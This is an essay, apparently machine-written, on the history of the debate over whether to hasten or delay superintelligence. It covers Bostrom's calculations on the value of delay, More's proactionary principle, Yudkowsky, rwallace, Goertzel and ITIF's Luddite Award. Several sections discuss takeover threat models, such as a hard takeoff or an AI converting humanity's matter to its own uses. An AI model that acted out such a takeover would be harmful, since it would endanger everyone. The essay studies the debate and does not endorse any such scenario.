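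These passages are strong evidence against the charge that Bostrom was generally hostile to technology, but weaker evidence that he gave stagnation much weight in practice. He thought stagnation much less likely than sudden extinction and advised readers not to let it dominate their thinking unless development slowed substantially. Someone who expects a temporary ban on AI to become permanent can therefore accept Bostrom's definition of existential risk and disagree with him only about the odds of stagnation.

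The paper also raises a harder problem for anyone who wants delay. Another of Bostrom's classes of catastrophe, "shrieks", covers futures in which humanity reaches posthumanity but achieves only a small part of what would be desirable. Many people would say a desirable future includes the people alive today. Bostrom observed that, if so, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would count as an existential disaster, because nearly everyone now living would be dead. He left open whether to define "desirable" this way.

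### One percentage point and ten million years

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an argument for haste. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars and that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, the region could support 10³⁸ minds at once. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay prevents 10³⁸ possible lives.

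Bostrom converted this to about 10²⁹ lives per second. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so he rounded up from about 3 × 10²⁸, but his argument depends only on the numbers being enormous. His more cautious estimate, which assumes ten billion biological people around each star, gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second, and that figure is correct.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should care far more about safety than speed, even though speed might seem to matter most, because extinction would lose all of a good future and a delay only its first years.

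If a good future would last *T* years and the chance of reaching it is *s*, its expected length is *sT*. A delay of *d* years that raises the chance by *Δ* changes the expected length to (*s* + *Δ*)(*T* − *d*), so the delay is worthwhile if *d* is less than *ΔT* / (*s* + *Δ*). If *T* is a billion years, raising the chance of survival from 99 to 100 percent justifies a delay of 10 million years, and raising it from 50 to 51 percent justifies almost 20 million. Bostrom did not set out this calculation, but it agrees with his figures. He noted that galaxies last for billions of years and valued one percentage point at "over 10 million years" of delay.

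The result holds only if a year in the distant future counts as much as a year now. If the value of the future shrinks by 1 percent each year, one percentage point of safety justifies only about one year of delay. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting because suffering seems no less bad when it happens later.

A delay is also worthwhile only if waiting is fairly safe. If wars, engineered plagues and other dangers carried a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, ten years of waiting would use up the percentage point gained. Ten million years is therefore an exchange rate between time and safety, not a delay anyone could sensibly plan. Bostrom thought people could realistically change the timing only by years or decades. The algebra also doesn't show that a particular delay would make anyone safer, which is what Leitl and Yudkowsky had disagreed about.

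According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now typically use Bostrom's phrase for the value lost through extinction or a flawed future. Bostrom had used it for the value lost through delay. He took that loss seriously, though he considered survival more important.

### What a year's delay costs people now alive

Bostrom's main calculation gives great weight to people who will never exist if humanity dies out. In the same paper, he also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which what matters is how things go for people who already exist or will exist anyway. If nobody now alive could live to enjoy the distant future, he wrote, extinction would mean that six billion people each lost an average of about 40 years. That would be a huge disaster, but on roughly the same scale as world poverty or disease.

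The balance changes if some people now alive might benefit from a cure for ageing. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of a cure arriving in time for them below about 1 percent. Someone with a person-affecting view would then have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and would have a reason to want faster progress. This is a more careful form of More's "serial extinction" argument, whose logic Bostrom had accepted by 2003.

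A simple calculation illustrates the size of the trade-off. The futurist Wood (2026), in *Removing the pressure to rush*, reports a common argument that ageing kills about 100,000 people each day that superintelligence is delayed. That is about 36 million deaths a year, or 0.45 percent of a world population of 8.1 billion. Suppose that superintelligence would end ageing at once and that all lives count equally. A year's delay would then be expected to save more of the people now alive than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.45 percentage points.

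The figure falls if superintelligence would cure only some people, or if ordinary medicine would soon cure them anyway. It rises to about 0.76 points if superintelligence would prevent the roughly 170,000 daily deaths from all causes. Counting all deaths equally is reasonable if ageing ends, because an eighty-year-old and a child would then both lose very long futures.

### Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing

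Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out the person-affecting case in detail. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately gives a longer life expectancy than never launching it when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33 percent.

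Bostrom also modelled waiting while researchers make the technology safer, because "now or never" is an artificial choice. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, the best delay is about nine years. With no progress on safety, waiting gains nothing, and under the model an immediate launch is best even at a 95 percent risk. But if people value future years 3 percent less for each year they have to wait, a launch with a 50 percent risk and no progress on safety is never worthwhile.

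These models overstate the harm of delay. To get a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom gave everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which in a population of 8.1 billion would mean about 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. The real rate is lower because most people alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. With the real rate in his formula, the best delay in the 20 percent case grows from eight months to about eleven years, or slightly less after allowing for the ageing of the present population.

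The table shows how much the choice of assumptions matters. It gives the longest delay that one percentage point of extra safety would justify when the starting risk is low.

| What counts | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| All future people, over a billion years | About 10 million years |
| All future people, with value falling 1% a year | About 1 year |
| People now alive, deaths from ageing only | About 2.2 years |
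| People now alive, deaths from all causes | About 1.3 years |
| People now alive, with the death rate in Bostrom's 2026 model | About 5 months |

Bostrom suggested an approach he called "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which developers would reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or perhaps a few years before full deployment, because researchers could learn most about safety once they had the real system to test. He warned that a badly designed pause could push work into secret or military projects, or let computing power accumulate until AI advanced explosively. He also wrote that the analysis alone did not support any particular policy.

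Bostrom's view did not change suddenly. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, already notes that the person-affecting view "favors speed". Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) had found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

Bostrom had strongly influenced the mathematician Olle Häggström's thinking on AI, but Häggström was appalled. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objected that Bostrom had left out future generations, most of what living people want besides a long and pleasant life, and consent. He thought a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone built superintelligence. The surgical comparison is weak on consent, because a patient normally accepts a risk for himself, whereas a developer would impose it on everyone.

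In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. The paper's simplest model does permit that gamble, since a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years of life is worth slightly more than a certain 40 years. Bostrom replied that he did not necessarily endorse the whole person-affecting view, but thought it could be part of a more plausible position. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it means nobody can read the paper as his final judgement on when to build superintelligence.

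Wood denies that people must choose between superintelligence and death from ageing. He wants researchers to combine existing biotechnology and AI to repair the bodily damage that causes ageing, starting with experiments on middle-aged mice. He has an interest in the argument because he runs a foundation that is raising money for those experiments. A treatment that works in mice may also fail in people. But Bostrom's own analysis supports Wood's reasoning. Bostrom wrote that it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch of superintelligence if people became confident that ageing would soon slow by 90 percent without it.

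### The precautionary and proactionary principles

More's *The Proactionary Principle* came out of the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit, a 2004 online conference whose keynote participants included Kurzweil and Bailey. More attacked the precautionary principle as biased against progress and offered a replacement. His targets were mainly campaigners against pesticides, genetically modified crops and medical biotechnology. The longevity site Fight Aging! welcomed the new principle as an answer to "luddite groups".

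The precautionary principle has no single wording. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, which More quoted, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stricter Wingspread Declaration covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity.

More revised his rule repeatedly. The 2004 version had seven clauses. The July 2005 version of *The Proactionary Principle* had ten, although More introduced it as having nine. The table follows the ten clauses of the nearly final text that he sent to the Extropy Institute's mailing list in November 2005.

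| More's clause | What it requires | Precautionary counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Those who want a restriction must justify it | Wingspread puts the burden on the innovator; Rio does not assign it |
| Objective methods | Use science, explicit forecasts and disinterested experts | Both allow action before the science is settled |
| Comprehensiveness | Count lost opportunities and the risks of alternatives, including doing nothing | Rio limits action to cost-effective measures; Wingspread has no such limit |
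| Openness | Consider everyone affected and let them contribute | None in the wording More quoted |
| Simplicity | Use methods no more complex than necessary | None |
| Priorities | Put immediate threats before distant ones and known threats before hypothetical ones; favour the highest expected value and give weight to irreversible harm | Rio singles out serious or irreversible damage; neither puts known threats first |
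| Proportionality | Restrict only if the probability and severity are both significant, and no more than the harm warrants | Wingspread applies to any threat of harm; Rio requires a serious or irreversible one |
| Trade-offs | Let people act on their different values where feasible | None |
| Symmetry | Judge natural and technological risks alike | Wingspread is about harm from human activities |
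| Review | Set a time to reconsider the decision | None |

More's best argument was about opportunity cost. A 2007 post on the economics site Econlib praised him for seeing that the progress people miss when someone prevents change is as real a loss as the harm that change does. Regulators can overlook this loss because patients who die for lack of a treatment that nobody developed do not know what they missed.

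Many of More's other criticisms apply to the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle but hardly at all to the Rio version. He complained that the principle relied on worst-case assumptions, left out the harm done by regulation and put an unfair burden on innovators. The Rio version's limits on severity and cost address much of this. More acknowledged the differences between the versions but still called all of them inadequate.

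In *Knowing and acting*, the philosophers Holbrook and Briggle (2013) describe the choice as one between fixing problems along the way and resolving them before acting. They add that which one people prefer probably depends on who gains and who is harmed. In their example, companies that extract fossil fuels profit from acting early, while people who live nearby may want more certainty about their water. Developers of a technology that caused extinction would die too, but they might still accept more risk than other people if they expected most of the profit or glory.

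### Applying both principles to an irreversible danger

Suppose an invention would end ageing but has, on the best available estimate, a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Nobody can safely test that estimate, because the experiment needed to settle it might itself kill everyone.

Wingspread would make the inventors wait until they had shown the invention to be safe. This would prevent the disaster if everyone obeyed, but Wingspread would require the same proof for a 0.0001 percent risk, and it would not take into account the people dying of old age in the meantime. A ban also threatens people's health, so a consistent regulator would have to require proof that the ban was safe too. Rio is more sensible because it permits early action against irreversible harm and requires attention to cost, but it does not show how to compare that cost with a small chance of extinction.

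The result under More's principle depends on which clauses a regulator stresses. The principle puts known and immediate threats, such as ageing, ahead of hypothetical or distant ones, and extinction by a new invention is hypothetical and may seem distant. That ranking and the principle's burden of proof favour going ahead. More also preferred "compensation and remediation" to prohibition and wanted people to learn by acting, but neither compensation nor learning is possible after extinction.

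More's clause on proportionality supports strong restrictions, provided that 5 percent counts as a significant probability. He let regulators discount a harm if people could adapt to it, but nobody can adapt to extinction. The expected-value test also supports strong restrictions. A 5 percent chance of killing 8.1 billion people amounts to about 400 million expected deaths, or about eleven years of deaths from ageing. Even for someone who cared only about people now alive, a delay of up to eleven years would therefore be worthwhile if it removed the risk completely. A regulator could thus order a long pause while following the proactionary principle.

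More did not say what to do when his priorities conflict. Ranking known threats first is a mistake when the risk is extinction, because such a threat can become "known and proven" in the ordinary sense only when it is too late. His clause on review also favours caution, since regulators could end a pause after ten years but could not revisit a launch that had killed everyone. But they would have to be willing to end the pause, and Bostrom warned in 2026 that a temporary moratorium might become a permanent ban.

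## 2008 to 2012: A new Luddism among technology enthusiasts?

Between 2001 and 2008, Yudkowsky went from urging people to build superintelligence quickly to warning nearly everyone who was trying to build it. He remained a transhumanist, and his warnings persuaded other technology enthusiasts. Some of their old allies therefore considered the new caution more dangerous than older kinds of Luddism.

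### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, recalled his father saying that under present-day rules the authorities would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read a book by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle that answered the famine predictions of the 1960s and 1970s. He came to see history as a struggle between the engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed vaccines, anaesthetics and steam engines. He especially distrusted anyone who said that technology had risks as well as benefits, because he assumed they wanted either easy applause or a ban.

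Yudkowsky still believed much of this in September 2008. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. A reader later objected that the estimate leaves out the quack remedies that nobody tries to sell because they would never pass. That criticism of the figures is fair, but someone who thinks regulators are far too cautious about medicine is not hostile to technology in general. Yudkowsky wrote the post about six years after he began to fear his own plans for AI.

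His first doubts were about nanotechnology. In 1997 or 1998 he heard fellow enthusiasts argue that people could easily defend themselves against molecular weapons, perhaps behind walls of diamond. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear bomb, and that programmers could not even secure computer networks, where they can observe and control every bit. During this argument he first realized that humanity might not survive. He concluded that AI must come before nanotechnology and that he should pursue it at full speed. In 2008 he admitted that he had already been planning to do so and had only found a new reason.

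The bigger change came in late 2002, when Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and worked out what they would really have done. He described this as the moment when "my childhood technophilia finally broke". Until then he had not really believed that a superintelligence could go wrong. He had also argued, as in his 2001 case against slowing down, that a careful project that waited would lose to careless ones. He now thought this argument missed the point, because even the best project in the race could be bad enough to kill everyone.

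He compared building an AI without fully understanding it to stepping on ground that might hide a landmine, and concluded that he should not take the step until he knew it was safe. This seems to contradict his 2001 argument against Leitl, but the two are compatible if his estimate of the danger had risen far above the 20 percent in his earlier example.

The landmine comparison is partly misleading, because a walker who stops is safe, while people would go on dying and other dangers would remain if humanity stopped. Yudkowsky himself put off writing code until he had a theory, but he still intended to build a superintelligence once he knew how.

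### "Why safety is not safe"

On 14 June 2009, a user named rwallace posted *Why safety is not safe* on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. The post opens with a story set exactly a thousand years later. A librarian travelling by horse and cart wants to know what ended a civilisation that had supposedly flown to the moon. He finds no sign of a global disaster and dies in bed, still wondering. Much later the sun grows hotter, and humanity dies out without having left Earth.

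The argument that follows has five premises:

1. Technological progress is fragile and can end without a catastrophe. In the fifteenth century, Chinese fleets under Admiral Zheng He reached East Africa. By the sixteenth the fleets were gone, for political reasons that historians still cannot fully explain.
2. When one civilisation faltered in the past, another carried on. Globalisation may soon leave no outsiders to do this.
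3. The present window for progress may close, and it may never open again.
4. People have to settle space while the window is open, because a species confined to Earth will eventually die out.
5. People hardly notice this danger. Evolution made them alert to leopards and enemies but not to slow decline, so ten people warn about the violent use of a new technology for every one who warns about doing without it. Yet the lack of better technology kills more than 50 million people a year.

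The conclusion was that humanity should advance as quickly as possible and that readers should remember the unseen deaths whenever they considered the "alleged dangers of technology".

The first two premises are plausible, although in the case of Zheng He's fleets one country gave up one technology, which is much less than the end of progress. The fourth is true over many millions of years. Nearly all the urgency therefore comes from the third premise, for which rwallace had little evidence. In a comment elsewhere on the site, rwallace pointed out that the most accessible fossil fuels, which powered the first industrial revolution, were largely gone.

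Other members disagreed about whether a collapsed society could industrialise again. One argued that miners had used up the minerals near the surface and that reaching the rest takes modern energy. Another replied that the ruins of an industrial civilisation would be better ore than any natural deposit. A doctoral student in sociology saw a less than 1 percent chance that scarcity would halve average incomes in many rich countries within fifty years. In these arguments, the members discussed whether the window could reopen but did not estimate when it would close.

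The fifth premise is a good reason to check one's fears, and a hostile AI does resemble the villains that rwallace thought people were too ready to see. But Yudkowsky had described the opposite bias in himself, saying he had overlooked the danger of nanotechnology for years because he was too attached to its benefits. Neither bias shows how large the risk from AI is.

One of the first people to reply to the post observed that the two sides wanted much the same future and differed only about the odds of stagnation and extinction. The commenter wrote that getting the first AI exactly right matters most if AI is going to improve itself suddenly, but that speed matters most if the future holds gradual space settlement and negligible danger from AI. They urged members to find out which was true rather than commit to a "pro-safety" or "pro-technology" side.

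### A Luddism that appeals to technophiles

In a November 2011 comment on another LessWrong post, rwallace wrote that the world had seen other kinds of Luddism, but that this one was "particularly lethal" because it appealed to people who had been technophiles. In rwallace's view, it would at best leave fewer people willing to work on real technological progress, and at worst lead to regulation that ended progress entirely.

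"Luddism" described these people poorly, since rwallace's own complaint was that they had loved technology. The charge makes more sense as a claim about consequences. A programmer who becomes afraid of AI may stop writing advanced software, which an ordinary opponent of technology was never going to write. A small change of opinion among enthusiasts might therefore slow a field more than a large one among the public.

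One member answered that the Singularity Institute seemed to oppose only work on general AI that lacked an explicit focus on making it friendly, and not progress in cheap energy, health, nanotechnology or better software engineering. The member thought the real Luddites of the day were the publishing and music industries. Rwallace replied that several people, including Yudkowsky some years earlier, had said otherwise, but that an official statement confirming the member's account would greatly improve the Institute's standing. Rwallace also agreed about the two industries, and considered the abuse of copyright and patent law a bigger threat than fear of superintelligence, which makes "particularly lethal" sound rather exaggerated.

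The defence was right about energy and health but not about nanotechnology. The defender had cited the blog of Michael Anissimov, a writer associated with the Institute, as proof that people there welcomed the field. Someone, apparently Anissimov, then replied that nanotechnology in human hands was "a bad idea" and that he wrote about it only to attract interested readers. He expected disaster unless a friendly superintelligence came first. The Institute's circle therefore included people who opposed at least two technologies because they might cause extinction, though this is still far from opposing technology as such.

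In *All of rwallace's Comments + Replies*, rwallace also argued that "there are no small pauses in progress". Movements and laws can't be switched off and on like light bulbs, and China's fleets, once halted, did not sail again twenty or two hundred years later. rwallace added that a serious attempt to stop AI would also stop progress in computers. This warning is more convincing for AI than as a general law. Governments restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer without ending progress in chemistry, but manufacturers could replace those chemicals, whereas AI runs on the same computers as other software.

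### EURISKO and the 1-in-50,000 estimate

The case Rwallace had in mind involved EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. It discovered new rules of thumb and could apply them to itself. Lenat used it to win a war-game tournament two years running but never released the source code. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong member suggested that the site's programmers recreate it to find out whether it had really worked.

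Yudkowsky was against it and glad that Lenat had kept the code private. He argued that a friendly AI would have to modify itself precisely, according to an exact theory of intelligence, while EURISKO threw together whatever worked. He said EURISKO was a first step on a path that "leads to shattered planets", though he did not claim that it was powerful enough to be dangerous itself.

Rwallace argued that the real danger was the belief in such dangers, because humanity needed smarter software to manage the complexity of advanced technology and might waste its only chance if its best minds turned away from ambitious projects. Rwallace imagined a young researcher who could have made a key discovery by rebuilding EURISKO, but became afraid of blowing up the world and went to work for a video-game company instead. A critic in the thread replied that six things would have to be true for this story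 to hold, and guessed a probability for each.

| Step in rwallace's argument | Critic's guess |
|---|---|
| Progress depends on breakthroughs in managing complexity | 50% |
| An AI cannot make itself much smarter by repeatedly rewriting itself | 90% |
| Human-level AI in the near future is neither dangerous nor possible | 90% |
| Someone working on such AI is nevertheless crucial to the breakthroughs | 10% |
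| Worries about friendliness put that person off | 1% |
| The window for scientific progress is short | 5% |

The product is about 0.002 percent, or 1 in 50,000. Another comment in the thread had suggested that people should at least ask whether anyone is looking into a danger if its probability is 1 in 10,000 or higher. By that standard, rwallace's fear could be ignored.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. It depends mostly on the last three guesses, for which the critic had no data. Raising them to 50, 10 and 20 percent, for example, gives about 1 in 250. To multiply the guesses, the critic must also make each one on the assumption that the earlier steps are true. If an unusual researcher really is crucial to the breakthroughs, the chance that fear drives away such a person depends on how many there are and how they talk to each other,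 which a separate guess of 1 percent cannot account for.

The critic also treated the loss as all-or-nothing, with one irreplaceable person either staying or leaving. Rwallace worried that progress would slow because many people would leave. If the window has a 5 percent chance of closing this century, spread evenly over the years, each year of delay in settling space adds about 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000, to the chance of failure. If worries about AI caused one year of delay, the added risk would be 25 times the critic's estimate.

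Even with this larger figure, someone who cares mainly about humanity's long future should accept a year's delay if it lowers the risk of extinction from AI by more than 0.05 percentage points. Another participant in the thread pointed out that acting against stagnation makes sense only if stagnation is the likelier disaster, because measures against one disaster make the other worse.

There is a little evidence about whether the warnings deterred anyone. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* (2013) cites Yudkowsky's worry as the reason for trying to repeat the war-game victory without rebuilding EURISKO. But the member who made the original proposal had another obstacle. He or she had read Lenat's papers and found that they did not explain how the program's main loop worked. Later comments on *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* mention a student rebuilding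 an earlier Lenat program for a school project, and the discovery of some of Lenat's source code in public archives. rwallace's fear that AI would run short of talent has not come true. The field has grown enormously since 2009, though nobody can say how fast it would have grown without the warnings.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel (2010) had a more personal reason to object in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He was building OpenCog, an open-source project in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. When he blogged about it, readers influenced by the Institute told him they hoped he would fail, so that he would not kill everybody. One wrote that going ahead without being completely sure it was safe amounted to "committing the Holocaust".

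Goertzel chaired the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ and advised the Institute, which, together with his company Novamente, had provided OpenCog's first funding in 2008. For a time he held the title of Director of Research at the Institute, though he directed only OpenCog there. The Institute later decided that the project no longer fitted its focus. Goertzel therefore had money, reputation and years of work at stake, and some reason to be disappointed. He also knew the Institute's arguments well, praised its conferences and never called its members Luddites. The Institute's funding of OpenCog is evidence that it had recently been willing to pay for practical AI development.

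By the "Scary Idea", he meant the claim that building advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe will very probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI might do so, but not that it probably would. Since he could not find the full argument written down anywhere, he reconstructed it from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
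2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for the real ones.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to go through a "hard takeoff", in which it improves itself so fast that nobody can stop it.
4. Unless its design is provably friendly, a hard takeoff will very probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

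Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible and doubted the other three. He considered human values robust because they had changed throughout history and already took many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had plainly reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected the path to that level to be fairly gradual. He had no strong opinion about what would follow a takeoff and expected to learn more from experiments.

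He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Such a proof would rest on a theory of physics that scientists might revise, and on a mathematical definition of "safe" that nobody had. He suspected that any practical AGI would be somewhat unpredictable. This is a serious objection to the Institute's research plan, but it does not refute the Scary Idea, because if an AGI without such a proof were almost certain to kill everyone, and proof were impossible, nobody should ever build one.

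His alternative was to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and scientists' assistants, study how they behaved, and develop a theory of their ethics from the results. Once people had learned more, humanity would decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. In the meantime, he thought people needed AGI to cure diseases and control other dangers. He answered the Holocaust comment with his own slogan, that anyone who avoided creating beneficial AGI over speculative fears was "killing my grandma". He renewed his objections in 2025, in reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

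### The answers to Goertzel

Some of the replies came in a LessWrong thread headed *Ben Goertzel* (2010). One member thought Goertzel had misunderstood the fragility of values. The main worry was that putting roughly human values into a machine is very hard and most programmers underestimate the difficulty, not that an AI with such values would drift away from them. This is a good answer to Goertzel's historical argument, because the gradual change of values among creatures with human brains is little evidence of whether a programmer can reproduce those values in something without one.

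Goertzel had a good answer to the first claim. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he pointed out that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. Developers choose their designs and can teach the minds they build. The odds for a random mind therefore matter only to the extent that developers fail to control what they build, so the dispute returns to how hard it is to give a machine human values.

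Another member argued in the thread that a sufficiently intelligent AI would trade with people because of comparative advantage, the principle that Finney had used against Joy. Someone pointed out in reply that both had overlooked a third option besides trading with people or ignoring them, which was that a powerful AI could take the matter they are made of and turn it into something more productive. The principle is reassuring only if people have enough power or legal protection to prevent that.

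The evidence available at the time better supported Goertzel's position on the speed of takeoff. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a much later assessment, judges that it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a fast takeoff, because the arguments for it had significant gaps. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* similarly argues that the wider case for Friendly AI skipped important steps. So far, AI developers have built many early-stage systems, and none has suddenly taken over the world.

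But the case for caution does not depend on the Scary Idea being probable. In Goertzel's reconstruction, the risk is the chance of a hard takeoff multiplied by the chance that it ends badly. The first two claims are reasons to think the second chance is high. If each chance were only 20 percent, the risk would be 4 percent, and removing it would justify almost nine years of delay at the present death rate from ageing, even for someone who cares only about the living. Goertzel was right that showing a disaster is possible does not show it is likely, but he would have needed to argue that it was very unlikely before his appeal to his grandmother could settle the matter.

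The argument then depends on whether a delay would remove the risk. Goertzel and rwallace both objected that nobody can work out how to make AI safe without building some. In a later exchange, rwallace put the chance of deducing a full design by "armchair thought" at zero. An opponent gave an example in which theory alone has a 1 percent chance of success, while experimenting has a 10 percent chance if people live to finish but a 95 percent chance of killing them first. Experimenting then succeeds only 0.5 percent of the time, so theory is more likely to succeed. The example works only if the experiments are extremely dangerous, and Goertzel denied that artificial toddlers and robot maids would be.

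Robin Hanson disagreed with both sides. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, he doubted that an unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. But he expected machine intelligence to speed up economic growth suddenly, and competition to produce creatures whose values people today would dislike. In that sense he thought a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI was likely. He found it acceptable, if not ideal, for descendants to have different values, and thought that trying to set up a world government to prevent it would be worse. Some of the dispute was therefore moral, since two people could make the same forecast and disagree about whether the outcome would be a catastrophe.

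Goertzel kept looking for a middle course. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) accepted that nobody could guarantee a friendly AGI but denied that the only choices were to throttle development or proceed recklessly. A month earlier, Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, had begun his dialogue with Goertzel by listing beliefs they shared, including that involuntary death is bad, that the right technology can prevent it, and that people can enhance themselves by merging with machines.

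## 2015 to 2018: The Luddite Award and Steven Pinker's defence of progress

In 2011 rwallace complained that fear of AI would scare off programmers. In 2015 a Washington think tank argued that it would scare off funding, and gave a mock prize, the Luddite Award, to people who had warned about AI. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that such warnings misread the evidence and encourage people to give up.

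### The award and its ten nominees

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a nonprofit institute founded in 2006 to advise policymakers on technology. Companies, charitable foundations and individuals fund its work. *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* (2016), a critical article in ACM Ubiquity, said that a handful of technology companies provided most of the money. A 2026 version of ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the donors of more than $10,000 a year. It also lists SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, and Anthropic, an AI company whose founders share many of the fears that ITIF mocked. Technology companies profit from investment in AI, so ITIF had an interest in the argument it made, though the argument could still be right.

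On 21 December 2015, ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award:

- "alarmists", including Musk and Stephen Hawking, who warned of an AI apocalypse
- campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", including Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky
- Vermont and other states, for limiting automatic licence-plate readers
- Europe, China and others, for favouring taxi drivers over car-sharing
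- the US paper industry, for opposing electronic labels
- California's governor, for vetoing radio tags in driving licences
- Wyoming, for effectively outlawing citizen science
- the Federal Communications Commission, for limiting broadband innovation
- the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically improved food
- Ohio and other states, for banning red-light cameras

ITIF (2015) wrote in its report on the nominees that neo-Luddites "seek a world that is largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change". Hardly any of the nominees fit that description. For example, a state can ban red-light cameras to protect privacy, and a paper company that opposes electronic labels is presumably protecting its sales.

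ITIF let anyone vote for the winner in an online poll. In January 2016, it announced that the AI alarmists had come first with 27 percent of the vote. It did not say how many people had voted, and the poll was open to all, so the result is poor evidence of public opinion. Musk was among the alarmists, but the main winners the year before were the states that stopped his car company, Tesla, from selling directly to customers.

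Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, connected the Luddite Award with an open letter against autonomous weapons that Musk and Hawking had signed. But the winners had warned about AI in general, and the campaign against autonomous weapons was a separate nominee that lost.

When Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, announced the result, he conceded that Musk and Hawking were not hostile to technology and accused them only of slowing it down. "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not," he said. He called them pioneers of science and technology, and found it hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research as Musk did. But he complained that they had demonised AI in the popular imagination and so encouraged a neo-Luddite mood in others.

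### Does alarm turn investors away?

Atkinson argued that talk of doom frightens politicians and the public, making them less willing to support AI research and use its products. In his account, public and private investment then falls, AI improves more slowly, and people wait longer for higher productivity and better wages. His conclusion that the warnings do more harm than good also depends on the assumption that they do little good, which he made because he thought superhuman AI was "a long, long way off".

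The AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied on Christmas Eve, while the poll was still open, in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015). They pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had signed open letters expressing the concerns ITIF was attacking. The computing pioneer Alan Turing had also thought superhuman machines could be a problem for humanity. Russell and Tegmark wrote that if Turing, Musk and Bill Gates were Luddites, the word had lost its meaning. They wanted AI research to continue and thought safety work would help it do so, because a serious failure could destroy public confidence.

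They replied that the field had received more investment than ever in the two years since the debate heated up. This included a billion dollars for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, and a large share of that came from Musk, "one of ITIF's alleged Luddites".

The general rise in funding is weaker evidence than Russell and Tegmark suggested, because it does not show how much would have been invested without the warnings. Suppose yearly investment rose from $1 billion to $3 billion during the debate. Without the warnings, it might have reached $4 billion, in which case ITIF was right, or only $2.5 billion, in which case the warnings helped. The rise in funding does show that alarm did not shrink the field, but Atkinson had claimed only that alarm would hold investment back.

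OpenAI is better evidence, because its funding can be traced to worry about AI. Musk was afraid of what AI might do and helped to pay for a laboratory that promised to develop it for everyone's benefit. The billion dollars was a pledge, and one laboratory can't show what happened across the industry, but the case does show that fear of AI can attract money. ITIF, by contrast, named no investor who had pulled out and no agency that had cut a budget in its announcement. The OpenAI case is also slightly awkward for Russell and Tegmark, since a warning that brings in money may speed up what it warns about.

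### What the "alarmists" wanted in 2015

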